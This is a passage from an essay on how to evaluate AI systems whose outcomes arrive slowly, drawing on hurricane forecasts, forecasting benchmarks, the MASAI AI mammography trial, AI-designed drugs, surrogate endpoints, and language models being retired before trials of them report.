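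The official forecast is also no longer an independent human baseline, because the Center began using AI models in its operations in 2025. Forecasters probably do better when they can see DeepMind's prediction, so the published gap may understate the model's lead over unaided humans. If forecasters follow the model more closely in future, the gap will shrink even if their own ability stays the same, and it will be harder to separate their contribution from the model's.

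The most important omission is consistency from one forecast to the next. A model can shift its track east and then back west in successive runs, but officials cannot order an evacuation, cancel it and order it again. The Center's forecasters therefore change their forecasts gradually, even though this loses some accuracy. From 2023 to 2025, their four- and five-day Atlantic forecasts changed less between updates than those of the five models compared, which did not include DeepMind's.

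Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to the Hawaiian island of Kauaʻi in September 2026, shows the difference. DeepMind had by far the lowest track error, but its forecasts jumped around before settling on an eastward shift. The official forecast moved steadily east and, in Franklin's view, settled on the right track sooner. A county official deciding whether to evacuate might reasonably have preferred the official forecast, despite its larger average error.

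A computer can measure how much a forecast changes from one update to the next as easily as it can measure the forecast's error, so judging steadiness doesn't require a return to expert grading. But a computer can't determine how many miles of accuracy are worth giving up for a steadier forecast.

Forecasts can also be scored by how much money they would save. Alet and colleagues calculate "relative economic value" for a user who takes precautions whenever the probability of damage is high enough. If boarding up a shop costs $1,000 and prevents a $20,000 loss, the owner should act whenever the chance of damage is above 5 percent. The better forecast leaves the owner with lower total costs over many storms. It is much harder to put a price on an unnecessary evacuation, or on residents ignoring the next warning, than on boarding up a shop.

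### Scoring probabilities

The shop owner needs a probability, but a single probability is hard to call right or wrong. If a forecaster gives a storm a 30 percent chance of intensifying rapidly and it does, the forecast may still have been a good one. Forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

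Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 80, 30 and 60 percent, and only the first happens. The squared differences are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, which average about 0.16. Someone who answered 50 percent every time would score 0.25. With that score as the baseline, the Hurricane Center's formula gives the forecaster a skill of about 35 percent.

Forecasters get the best expected Brier score, which is the lowest, by reporting the probability they actually believe. If an event's true probability is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p equals q. The second is the uncertainty in the event itself, which no forecaster can remove. With a true probability of 70 percent, saying 70 percent gives an expected score of 0.21, while exaggerating to 90 percent gives 0.25. Statisticians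 call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

A related test is calibration, meaning that events given a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time. In 2025, the Center made 664 forecasts of whether a disturbance in the Atlantic would become a tropical cyclone. Its two-day forecasts were generally well calibrated. In its seven-day forecasts, disturbances given lower probabilities became cyclones more often than forecast. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a forecaster who gave every disturbance the long-run average chance would be well calibrated but wouldn't help anyone tell which disturbances were more likely to become cyclones.

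Brier scores also help locate a model's strengths. Local 10 reports that DeepMind's ensemble was the best system tested in 2025 at predicting rapid intensification two to three days ahead, but that it struggled at shorter range.

### Elections, wars and prices

The same arithmetic works for world events, such as whether a government will fall by June or a central bank will cut interest rates. In forecasting tournaments, many people give probabilities for the same questions, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. In a tournament that began in 2011 with funding from the US intelligence agencies, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues identified "superforecasters", people whose records were consistently among the best. Superforecasters are chosen by their scores rather than their credentials, which makes them a better comparison for AI than a panel of pundits.

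ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores AI models and superforecasters on the same scale. It asks about events that have not yet happened, so the answers cannot be in a model's training data. In October 2025 the institute reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model it had tested, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. These scores correspond to typical misses of about 28 and 32 percentage points. The institute projected from the trend that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026. Much stronger models have come out since then, so the comparison is weak evidence about who is ahead now.

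Forecasts of world events are harder to score fairly than hurricane forecasts. Somebody has to write each question with a deadline and a rule for settling it, and "will the ceasefire hold?" has no answer until they define a violation. The choice of questions also affects the scores. A forecaster who gives each of many unlikely events a 1 percent chance will score almost perfectly if none of them happens, which is why ForecastBench adjusts scores for question difficulty. Outcomes are also connected, since a single war can decide dozens of questions about oil prices, elections and sanctions, much as one hurricane accounts for dozens of forecasts.

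### Questions that take decades

We can't compute a Brier score for a forecast about 2060 until 2060, which is too late to help us decide whether to trust the forecaster.

Even once the outcome is known, it will be a single result. Suppose one system gives a catastrophe by 2060 a 1 percent chance and another gives it 10 percent. If the catastrophe does not happen, they score 0.0001 and 0.01, and the first looks better. But the second also gave a 90 percent chance of no catastrophe, so the result is only weak evidence against it. Telling which system forecasts better would take many comparable questions. Forecasters could answer hundreds of questions about 2060 at once, but the same few developments might decide most of them. Using separate periods would reduce that overlap, but ten 30-year periods would take 300 years.

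Success on short-range questions is some evidence of good judgment, but the hurricane results are a reason not to rely on it when choosing whom to trust on long-range ones. In the Atlantic in 2025, DeepMind's errors were 18 percent smaller than the official forecast's at three days but 3 percent larger at five. In the eastern Pacific, its lead grew between three and five days. If the ranking can change when forecasts extend two days further, a good record on questions that resolve within a year is weak support for a forecast about 2060.

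## Waiting for results: slow outcomes and early indicators

The second condition is that results arrive in time to affect decisions about the system. The outcome lag is the time between a system's action and the outcome people use to judge it. Hurricane forecasts meet the condition because their lag is only days, but forecasts about 2060 cannot meet it. Much of medicine falls in between. A new way of reading scans may take years to affect how long patients live, and hospitals have to decide before then whether to use it.

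Evaluators can wait for a slow outcome or rely on an earlier measurement they believe predicts it. The largest completed trial of AI in cancer screening shows what each option involves.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI, short for Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence, compared two ways of reading mammograms at four sites in southwest Sweden. Under the standard method, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either method.

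| Date of report | Result | AI group | Standard group |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Readings by radiologists (first 80,033 women) | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| March 2025 | Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| January 2026 | Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| None yet | Deaths from breast cancer | unknown | unknown |

The workload results came first because they required only a count of readings. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) reported in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the AI group needed 44 percent fewer readings than the standard group. They also checked safety against a minimum acceptable detection rate of 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The rate was 6.1 in the AI group and 5.1 with standard reading.

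Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) then reported the detection results for the whole trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29 percent, while false positives hardly changed.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screen, either before the next one or within two years. Readers missed some that were visible on the mammogram, while others grew quickly afterwards. Researchers can count these cancers without anyone grading the AI's reading of the scan, but they have to wait for the diagnoses. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the count in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* in January 2026, almost five years after the first woman joined the trial. There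 were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it.

### Non-inferiority and the 12 percent headlines

MASAI tested whether AI-supported reading was non-inferior, meaning not worse than standard reading by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 20 percent. The AI group's interval cancer rate was 0.88 times the standard group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end was just below 1.20, so AI-supported reading met the test for non-inferiority.

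The data are compatible with an interval cancer rate anywhere from 35 percent lower with AI to 18 percent higher. To show that AI reduced interval cancers, the whole confidence interval for the ratio would have had to be below 1. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the same result as 0.21 fewer cases per 1,000 women with AI, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 41 percent of the time.

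Much of the coverage reported a reduction anyway. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reported that AI cut later diagnoses by 12 percent. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, wrote of "significant decreases", which is wrong in the statistical sense. An expert panel correctly described the 12 percent as nonsignificant in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The figure is the trial's best estimate, but it comes from a difference of 11 women among more than 100,000.

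Non-inferiority was still a useful result. If AI-supported reading misses about as many cancers as standard reading but needs only a little over half as many readings by radiologists, a health service short of radiologists has a good reason to adopt it.

### More cancers found, few fewer later

Anyone judging the system in March 2025 had only the detection figures, and might have expected a large fall in interval cancers. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening. If all of those would otherwise have surfaced within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer. Across screening and follow-up, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other group.

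Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers to start with, so the remaining 65 need explaining. Chance may account for some. Others may be slow-growing tumours that standard reading would have caught at a later screening round, in which case the AI group should have fewer cancers in that round. The rest may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused symptoms or death. Estimates of overdiagnosis in breast screening range from about 10 percent to more than 50 percent, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

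The types of cancer are mildly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cases, 53 were invasive. The other 23 were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread into surrounding tissue, and none of the increase was in the lowest grade, where overdiagnosis is most likely. The European panel concluded that the extra detection was probably a real benefit. That may be right, but most of the extra invasive tumours were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Both successful early detection and some overdiagnosis would produce that pattern.

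The trial's sensitivity figures have a related weakness. Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, and it was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without. If AI had prevented no interval cancers, both groups would have had 93, and sensitivity with AI would still have been 338 out of 431, or 78.4 percent. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, whether or not finding them helped anyone.

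An earlier indicator had also suggested a larger effect. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran an AI system on the previous mammograms of 429 women who were later diagnosed with interval cancers. According to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, the system gave the highest risk score and marked the right place in 83 cases, which implied a possible 19 percent reduction in interval cancers. MASAI's confidence interval includes that figure, so the trial does not refute it. But the 2021 calculation assumed that radiologists would act on every correct mark, and in practice they may dismiss some.

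### Deaths, and decisions made before the results

Screening is meant to prevent deaths, and MASAI has no results on deaths. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, was more cautious. He noted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the trial had not evaluated long-term outcomes, and he called lower mortality a potential effect.

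Many Swedish regions had started to introduce AI-supported screening before the interval cancer results came out, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. England instead started its own trial in November 2026, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If the trial follows its last participants for two years, as MASAI did, its interval cancer results will not be complete until about 2031.

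Waiting sometimes produces a much clearer answer. In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, an AI program scored mammograms that radiologists had already cleared. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* explains that the researchers invited women with scores in the top 6.9 percent and randomly assigned half of those who took part to an extra MRI scan. In 2024, they reported the cancers that MRI had found. The main outcome, which combined interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 millimetres and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes, took 27 months of follow-up. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that it occurred in 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without. With 1,315 women in two groups of similar size, that is roughly 3 cases against 17.

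Since every woman in the trial had a high AI score, the difference is mainly evidence that MRI works. The evidence that AI chose the right women comes from a looser comparison with DENSE, a Dutch trial that selected women with very dense breasts. Extra MRI prevented 4.1 interval cancers per 1,000 women in DENSE and 19.4 in the Swedish trial. The two trials studied different populations, so some of that gap may not be due to the AI.

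### AI-designed drugs

Drugs have an even longer outcome lag. A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials before a regulator decides whether to approve it. The table gives phase lengths and pass rates from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as collected in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Industry figures come from a 2021 report by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, on trials from 2011 to 2020. The last column comes from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024), which tracked AI-focused companies' drugs up to the end of 2023.

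| Phase | Question | Patients | Usual length | Pass rate, FDA | Pass rate, industry | Pass rate, AI drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20–100 | Several months | 70% | 52% | 80–90% |
| 2 | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 33% | 29% | About 40% |
| 3 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 25–30% | 58% | Too few to measure |

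AI drugs did clearly better in phase 1, but that phase mostly tests whether people can tolerate the drug. The phase 2 figure comes from only ten drugs and is close to the average for other drugs. AI may therefore be good at designing molecules that behave well in the body but not yet better at choosing which biological process to interfere with. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, also reports that the phase 1 advantage might not last, and cites Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS, which failed in an early trial.

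No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Takeda acquired from Nimbus Therapeutics. In two phase 3 trials, about 70 percent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on placebo. The FDA expects to decide in early 2027. Nimbus identified the compound in 2020 using physics-based simulation and machine learning, and its head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". Psoriasis is an easy case for judging by outcomes, because clear skin is what the patient wants and it appears within months, but the FDA's decision will still come about seven years after the discovery.

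Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, has a better claim to the label because the company used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. It is meant to treat a slower disease, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. The phase 2a trial, an early test in patients, mainly tested safety. It randomly assigned 71 people in China to placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, while they continued their usual medicines (*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the design).

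The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo. Each group had about 18 patients, so a few unusual ones could have shifted the averages a lot, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years. The trial therefore did not settle whether AI can identify a target and design a molecule, although McTiernan (2026) writes in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* that it did.

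Another drug for the same disease shows that a good 12-week result doesn't guarantee success in a longer trial. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* describes a 12-week trial in which bexotegrast, a drug with no particular connection to AI, slowed the loss of lung capacity. Its developer, Pliant Therapeutics, then planned a 52-week trial with 1,113 patients. European sites opened in July 2024, and the trial had ended by April 2025, according to ctis.eu, a site that lists European trials. Pliant stopped the trial on the recommendation of its independent safety board.

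Insilico announced in September 2026 that it had treated the first patient in rentosertib's phase 3 trial (Insilico Medicine (2026)). The trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and treat each of them for a year. The main results will take longer, because finding the patients takes much longer than treating any one of them. The registry's estimate is October 2029, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The main result will be the yearly decline in lung capacity, which doctors measure partly because it helps to predict death, as Respiratory Therapy notes. The phase 3 trial will therefore also rely on an early indicator.

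### When an early indicator misleads

Lung capacity and interval cancers are both surrogate endpoints, early measurements that researchers use in place of a later outcome. A surrogate has to do more than predict the outcome. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion. Once you know a patient's surrogate measurement, learning which treatment the patient received should not improve your prediction of the outcome. In other words, the surrogate must account for the treatment's entire effect on the outcome.

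The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the classic case of a surrogate that predicted the outcome but failed as a guide to treatment. Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those who have them frequently are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors were prescribing drugs to suppress the extra beats, on the reasonable assumption that this would save lives. To test that assumption, CAST researchers first gave the drugs to every patient. For the main comparison, they then took only the patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed and randomly assigned them to stay on a drug or switch to a placebo.

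Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991). After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 percent) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent). Irregular rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused 43 of the deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group.

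The likely explanation is that the drugs suppressed harmless extra beats but could also set off a fatal rhythm, especially in a damaged heart. If the surrogate had met Prentice's criterion, patients with equally few extra beats would have had the same risk of death with or without a drug, but their risks differed. Experts had seen the surrogate improve in patient after patient, and the harm became clear only when a randomised trial counted deaths.

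Prentice's criterion is hard to use in advance, because checking it for a treatment requires data on the final outcome under that treatment. Researchers often settle for checking whether, across many past trials, the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved the outcome most. This is good evidence about treatments similar to those in the trials.

### Combining several indicators

Several surrogates together are less likely than one to miss part of a treatment's effect. *The Surrogate Index* (2019), by the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang, proposes a way to combine them. Suppose a government wants to know whether an AI career adviser helps unemployed people work more over the next nine years, but has to decide within two years.

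1. Researchers take older records of jobseekers, which cover both the early measurements and the full nine years. They fit a formula that predicts the long-term outcome from the early measurements. Say it is: months worked = 20 + 30 (if the person had a job after 6 months) + 40 (if the person had a job after 18 months).
2. They run a new experiment, assigning jobseekers at random to the AI adviser or to the usual service, and record only the early measurements. With the AI adviser, 50 percent have a job after 6 months and 60 percent after 18. With the usual service, the figures are 40 and 50 percent.
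3. They put each group's early results into the formula. The AI group's predicted average is 20 + 15 + 24 = 59 months, and the other group's is 20 + 12 + 20 = 52.
4. The difference, 7 months of extra work per person, is the estimated long-term effect.

The key assumption is Prentice's, applied to the whole set of early measurements in the formula. The AI adviser must affect long-term employment only through those measurements. Suppose it places people quickly in jobs that tend not to last, and they work 5 months less over the nine years than other people with the same early record. The true benefit would then be 2 months, but the early data would be the same. The method also assumes that the relationship between early and later employment has not changed since the older records were collected. A recession or a wave of automation could change it.

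Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training experiment in California that already had nine years of results. Employment over the first year and a half was enough to estimate the nine-year effect accurately, with standard errors 35 percent smaller. However, job training is a familiar kind of programme, and the people in it found work in much the same ways as other jobseekers. Athey and colleagues also propose checking the index against intermediate results as they arrive. In the job-training case, researchers could compare predicted and actual employment after three years, and a shortfall would be a sign that the jobs were not lasting.

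### New routes to the same measurement

Nearly all the evidence for existing surrogates comes from human practice, but a superhuman system may improve a surrogate measurement in a way no human has tried. In that case, whether the surrogate still predicts the outcome depends on why it did so before.

If a measurement reflects the thing that harms patients, how it was improved matters less. A woman whose dangerous tumour is removed at 10 millimetres instead of 25 should benefit equally whether a radiologist or a computer program spotted it. Interval cancers are fairly close to this kind of surrogate, which is a good reason to give them more weight than the number of cancers found at screening. In CAST, by contrast, few extra heartbeats were a sign of a healthier heart in untreated patients, but the drugs reduced the extra beats without making the heart healthier.

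Developers updated Transpara, the AI program used in the MASAI trial, while the trial was under way. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the trial's version with a newer one. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 percent, but to only 44.5 percent of interval cancers, compared with 45.0 percent before. Radiologists had already recognised the cancers found at screening, so the update made the program agree with them more often without making it better at flagging the cancers they had missed. Someone who compared the versions only on cancers found at screening would have expected an improvement that the interval cancer results do not show.

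The problem is sharper for rentosertib because none of the three approved drugs that McTiernan lists for the disease acts on TNIK. Doctors' experience of how lung capacity relates to survival therefore comes from patients who took other drugs or none. Rentosertib might improve both lung capacity and survival, or it might also do harm that a breathing test cannot detect. Every drug with a new mechanism carries this uncertainty, whether or not AI designed it. AI could make the uncertainty more common by producing such drugs faster than trials can follow them to the final outcome. Training a system directly on the surrogate would further weaken its link to that outcome.

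Requiring the final outcome before any use would be too strict, because patients with a fatal lung disease cannot wait a decade for perfect evidence. A better rule is to act on the surrogate when the evidence for it is good and keep following the randomised groups afterwards, particularly when a system has reached the result in an unfamiliar way. In MASAI this would be fairly cheap, since Sweden already keeps national registers of cancers and causes of death. Researchers could compare deaths in the two groups for years, although later screening with AI in both groups would gradually make any difference harder to detect.

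## Models replaced before their results arrive

A trial with long follow-up tests the version of a system that was in use when the trial began. If the developer has replaced that version by the time the results arrive, the results may be accurate but too late to guide a decision about the system now on sale. This is mostly not a problem for hurricane models, because forecasters can check a predicted track within days. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and most AI assistants, change much faster than researchers can measure most medical outcomes.

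### Release and retirement dates

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* and OpenAI's *Changelog* list each company's model launch dates. The table covers two of their main model lines through most of 2026.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Weeks after the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 9 |
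| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | |
| GPT-5.5 | 24 April | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 8 |

Some of these releases are small updates. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) write in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* that developers replace a model family every six to nine months, a slower pace than the table's. At that pace, a system is about three to four generations old by the time its two-year outcomes are known. It would be about 13 versions behind if every release counted, at the pace in the table. The MASAI screening trial took almost five years from its first participant to its main result, and a language-model trial of that length would report on a system seven to ten generations old.

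Developers also withdraw old versions. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Opus 4.1 stopped answering requests on 5 August 2026, one year after the date in its full name. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months. Anthropic generally promises only to keep its current models for at least a year after launch. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after the date in its name, and GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months for generally available models, but it gave only three months for GPT-4o.

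A two-year trial could therefore lose access to its system halfway through. Anthropic lets researchers apply for continued access to certain retired models and has committed to keeping the models' weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. OpenAI sometimes offers customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown. But a clinic cannot count on either option. The first Penda study in Nairobi, in early 2025, tested an assistant that ran on GPT-4o. A clinic that wanted to adopt the assistant in February 2027 because of that study would probably have to run it on a different model.

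Even a model that remains available can change under the same name. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. OpenAI's "chat-latest" model name pointed to five successive versions between May and October. If researchers recorded only that name in a trial, readers would not be able to tell which version they had tested.

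### How old the published evidence is

Evaluation lag is the time between a model's release and the publication of a study that tests it. Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured it across 11,628 papers that the medical database PubMed listed from January 2023 to June 2026. About half of the papers named a model with a known release date. Among those, the mean lag grew from 1.33 quarters (four months) at the start of the period to 6.08 quarters (18 months) at the end.

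Part of that growth in lag was unavoidable, since ChatGPT was only a few months old in early 2023 and few studies could have had a long lag. A model family that gets no new releases also grows a quarter older every quarter. To allow for this, Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated that the mean lag would have reached 10.92 quarters if researchers had kept studying the same mix of families as in 2023. Researchers did move to newer models, but only a little more than half as fast as needed to keep the lag steady.

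Randomised trials, the strongest studies, tested some of the oldest models. Only 84 of the papers were randomised trials, and 58 of those named a datable model in the title or abstract. The median age of the models in those 58 trials was 21 months, compared with three months for preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. In 62 percent of the trials, the model came from a discontinued family (one with no release since the end of 2023), compared with 16 percent of preprints.

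The 62 percent may be somewhat too high. Bin Tareaf and colleagues grouped "ChatGPT" with GPT-3.5, the model it launched with, but half of the trials gave no version in the title or abstract, and some of those may have used a newer model. The full papers may specify the version, but if a paper doesn't, readers can't tell which system its results apply to.

In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined whether newer models had already come out when studies were published, using 1,845 publications that compared language models with each other, with benchmarks or with people, in medicine and other fields. Of the 711 publications from 2026 whose model had an identifiable successor, 690 (97 percent) appeared after the successor's release, up from 69 percent in 2023. The median model was slightly younger in 2026 than in 2025 (531 days against 557), so slower studies do not explain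 the increase. The collection is not a random sample, and a successor isn't always better at the task studied.

Faster peer review would help only a little. Gabashvili found 494 journal articles that had a usable submission date and whose model had been overtaken by a newer one by publication. In 398 of them (81 percent), the newer model was already out when the journal received the manuscript. Across all the articles with usable dates, the median model was 299 days old at submission, and the journal then took a median of 137 days. Most of these comparisons need no long wait for an outcome, but a study that follows patients for two years adds those two years to the delay.

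Once a developer retires a model, researchers without special access can no longer repeat studies that used it or run it beside the new version. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) matched 8,931 mentions of models in medical papers to the developers' retirement dates. For 42 percent of the mentions, the developer had retired the model before the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. Of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 57 appeared after the model was retired.

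The share is probably above half by now. GPT-4o accounted for 15 percent of the mentions, and it had no retirement date when Wolfrath and colleagues compiled their list. OpenAI has since scheduled its retirement for January 2027, so every GPT-4o paper published after mid-January 2025 falls within the two-year limit.

### Slow trials or old choices

Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that trials are out of date mainly because of the models researchers choose, rather than the time trials take. Researchers could change that choice. Among papers on model families that were still getting releases, randomised trials were just 0.02 quarters (about two days) further behind than other studies, with a confidence interval of roughly half a quarter either way.

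That conclusion rests on 22 trials and is weaker than it looks because of how the study measures lag. It counts from the model family's most recent release before publication, even if the researchers tested an older version. Suppose a trial published in July 2026 tested a version from January 2025, and the developer released another version in the same family in April 2026. The tested system would be 18 months old at publication, but the recorded lag would be one quarter. Families still under development get regular releases, so trials of them will look fairly current even if they took a long time. Bin Tareaf and colleagues chose this measure to be charitable to the studies. It makes their overall figures cautious, but it also hides much of the delay that this comparison was meant to detect.

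A trial's length can also determine which group it falls into. A team that picked GPT-3.5 in early 2023 chose a model that was only months old. If the trial came out in 2025, the analysis would count it as a study of a discontinued family, and the team would seem to have chosen an outdated model when the trial was just slow.

None of the trials can provide much evidence about outcomes that take years. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a trial of it that appeared by June 2026 had at most three and a half years for planning, enrolment, follow-up and review. The advice to start with the newest model is still good, particularly for a trial with a two-week outcome, where an old model may account for most of the lag. But even a model released on the day a two-year follow-up starts will be two years old when the follow-up ends.

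### What carries over to the next version

Evidence about an old model can still help judge its successor. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) proposes asking how fast each claim in a paper goes out of date instead of how old the paper is. Accuracy scores, rankings and statements that AI cannot do something are likely to go out of date fastest. Findings about people, such as how far they trust a system or how it changes their work, may last longer. Iacono offers this as a reporting aid and has not tested it.

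In the second Penda trial, clinicians seldom followed the assistant's red-alert advice in full. This finding should remain useful after the model is replaced, because the same habit would probably limit the effect of a more accurate model too, at least until clinicians learned to trust it more.

A finding that patients did better is harder to carry over, because the new version must be at least as good as the old one at whatever produced the benefit. Evaluators have to check this with something quicker than the original outcome, which in practice would be a benchmark or a panel of experts. A panel may be unable to grade a superhuman system's changed answers. Benchmarks can also mislead, as with the Transpara update that did better only on cancers radiologists had already found.

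Researchers rarely make even the quick check. Iacono examined 40 studies from the year to July 2026 and found only three that had clearly rerun any of their tests on a successor model. Iacono chose the studies for variety, so three in 40 is not an estimate for the whole field.

An upgrade can also make results worse while making the model more accurate. Suppose an old version makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. The clinicians who use it know its weak points and catch 70, so 30 reach patients. The new version makes 60 errors, but 40 of them are of an unfamiliar kind. If clinicians catch 14 of the 20 familiar errors and 10 of the 40 unfamiliar ones, 36 reach patients. The clinicians would probably eventually learn to catch the new kind of error, unless the model was upgraded again before they did.

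The software around a model can also fail. Anthropic warned in September that code written for Claude Sonnet 5 could break on Sonnet 5.5 in five ways. Faults that stop a request are easy to notice. The image bug in GPT-6 Sol was more worrying because the model kept answering but gave worse answers.

### Testing a system that keeps changing

The simplest remedy is to freeze the system during the trial. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) explains that trials usually prohibit changes to an algorithm once they have started, although the algorithm may update itself by rules fixed in advance. Testing a frozen system gives clear results about one version, provided that version still exists when the trial ends. Wolfrath and colleagues therefore recommend open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, for work that others must be able to repeat years later.

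The drawback is that the hospital has good evidence for an old model and little for the new ones. For a narrow task with serious consequences, keeping the old model may well be the right choice. Its weights don't deteriorate, although patients and treatments may change. The case for keeping it is weaker when newer models are much more capable, because patients miss out on the improvement while the hospital waits for evidence.

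Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest allowing the model to be replaced during the trial. Researchers would randomly assign patients to ordinary care or to care with whichever version was current. The comparison remains fair as long as both groups are enrolled over the same period, but the result is an average over versions. Suppose a trial uses three versions in turn, each for a third of the patients, and they add 4, 4 and −2 recoveries per 100 patients. The trial would show an average benefit of 2 recoveries per 100 even though the latest version was doing harm. Researchers could detect this by checking each version separately, but only in a large trial, because using a third of the patients makes the confidence interval about 1.7 times as wide (the square root of 3).

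For some systems, researchers can reuse results from the previous version. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes a trial design for models that estimate a patient's risk to guide treatment. If the old and new versions put a patient in the same risk category, the patient should get the same care with either, so the outcome recorded for the old version can count for both. If the versions agree on 90 percent of patients, a new trial needs fresh data only on the other 10 percent. The paper includes a checklist for deciding whether reuse is valid, which requires that the patients and the way of measuring outcomes have not changed much. The design would be hard to apply to chatbots because they rarely give the same answer twice.

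Platform trials add new treatments as they appear, so *Challenges and Opportunities in Statistical Analyses and Designs for Neuroscience Clinical Trials* (2026) calls the design "perpetual". Several treatments share one comparison group. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes these trials as built around a disease instead of a particular treatment. In the breast cancer trial I-SPY 2, researchers set rules beforehand for which drug combinations move on to further testing and which drop out. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) stresses that regulators, clinicians and patients must be able to inspect such rules before the trial starts.

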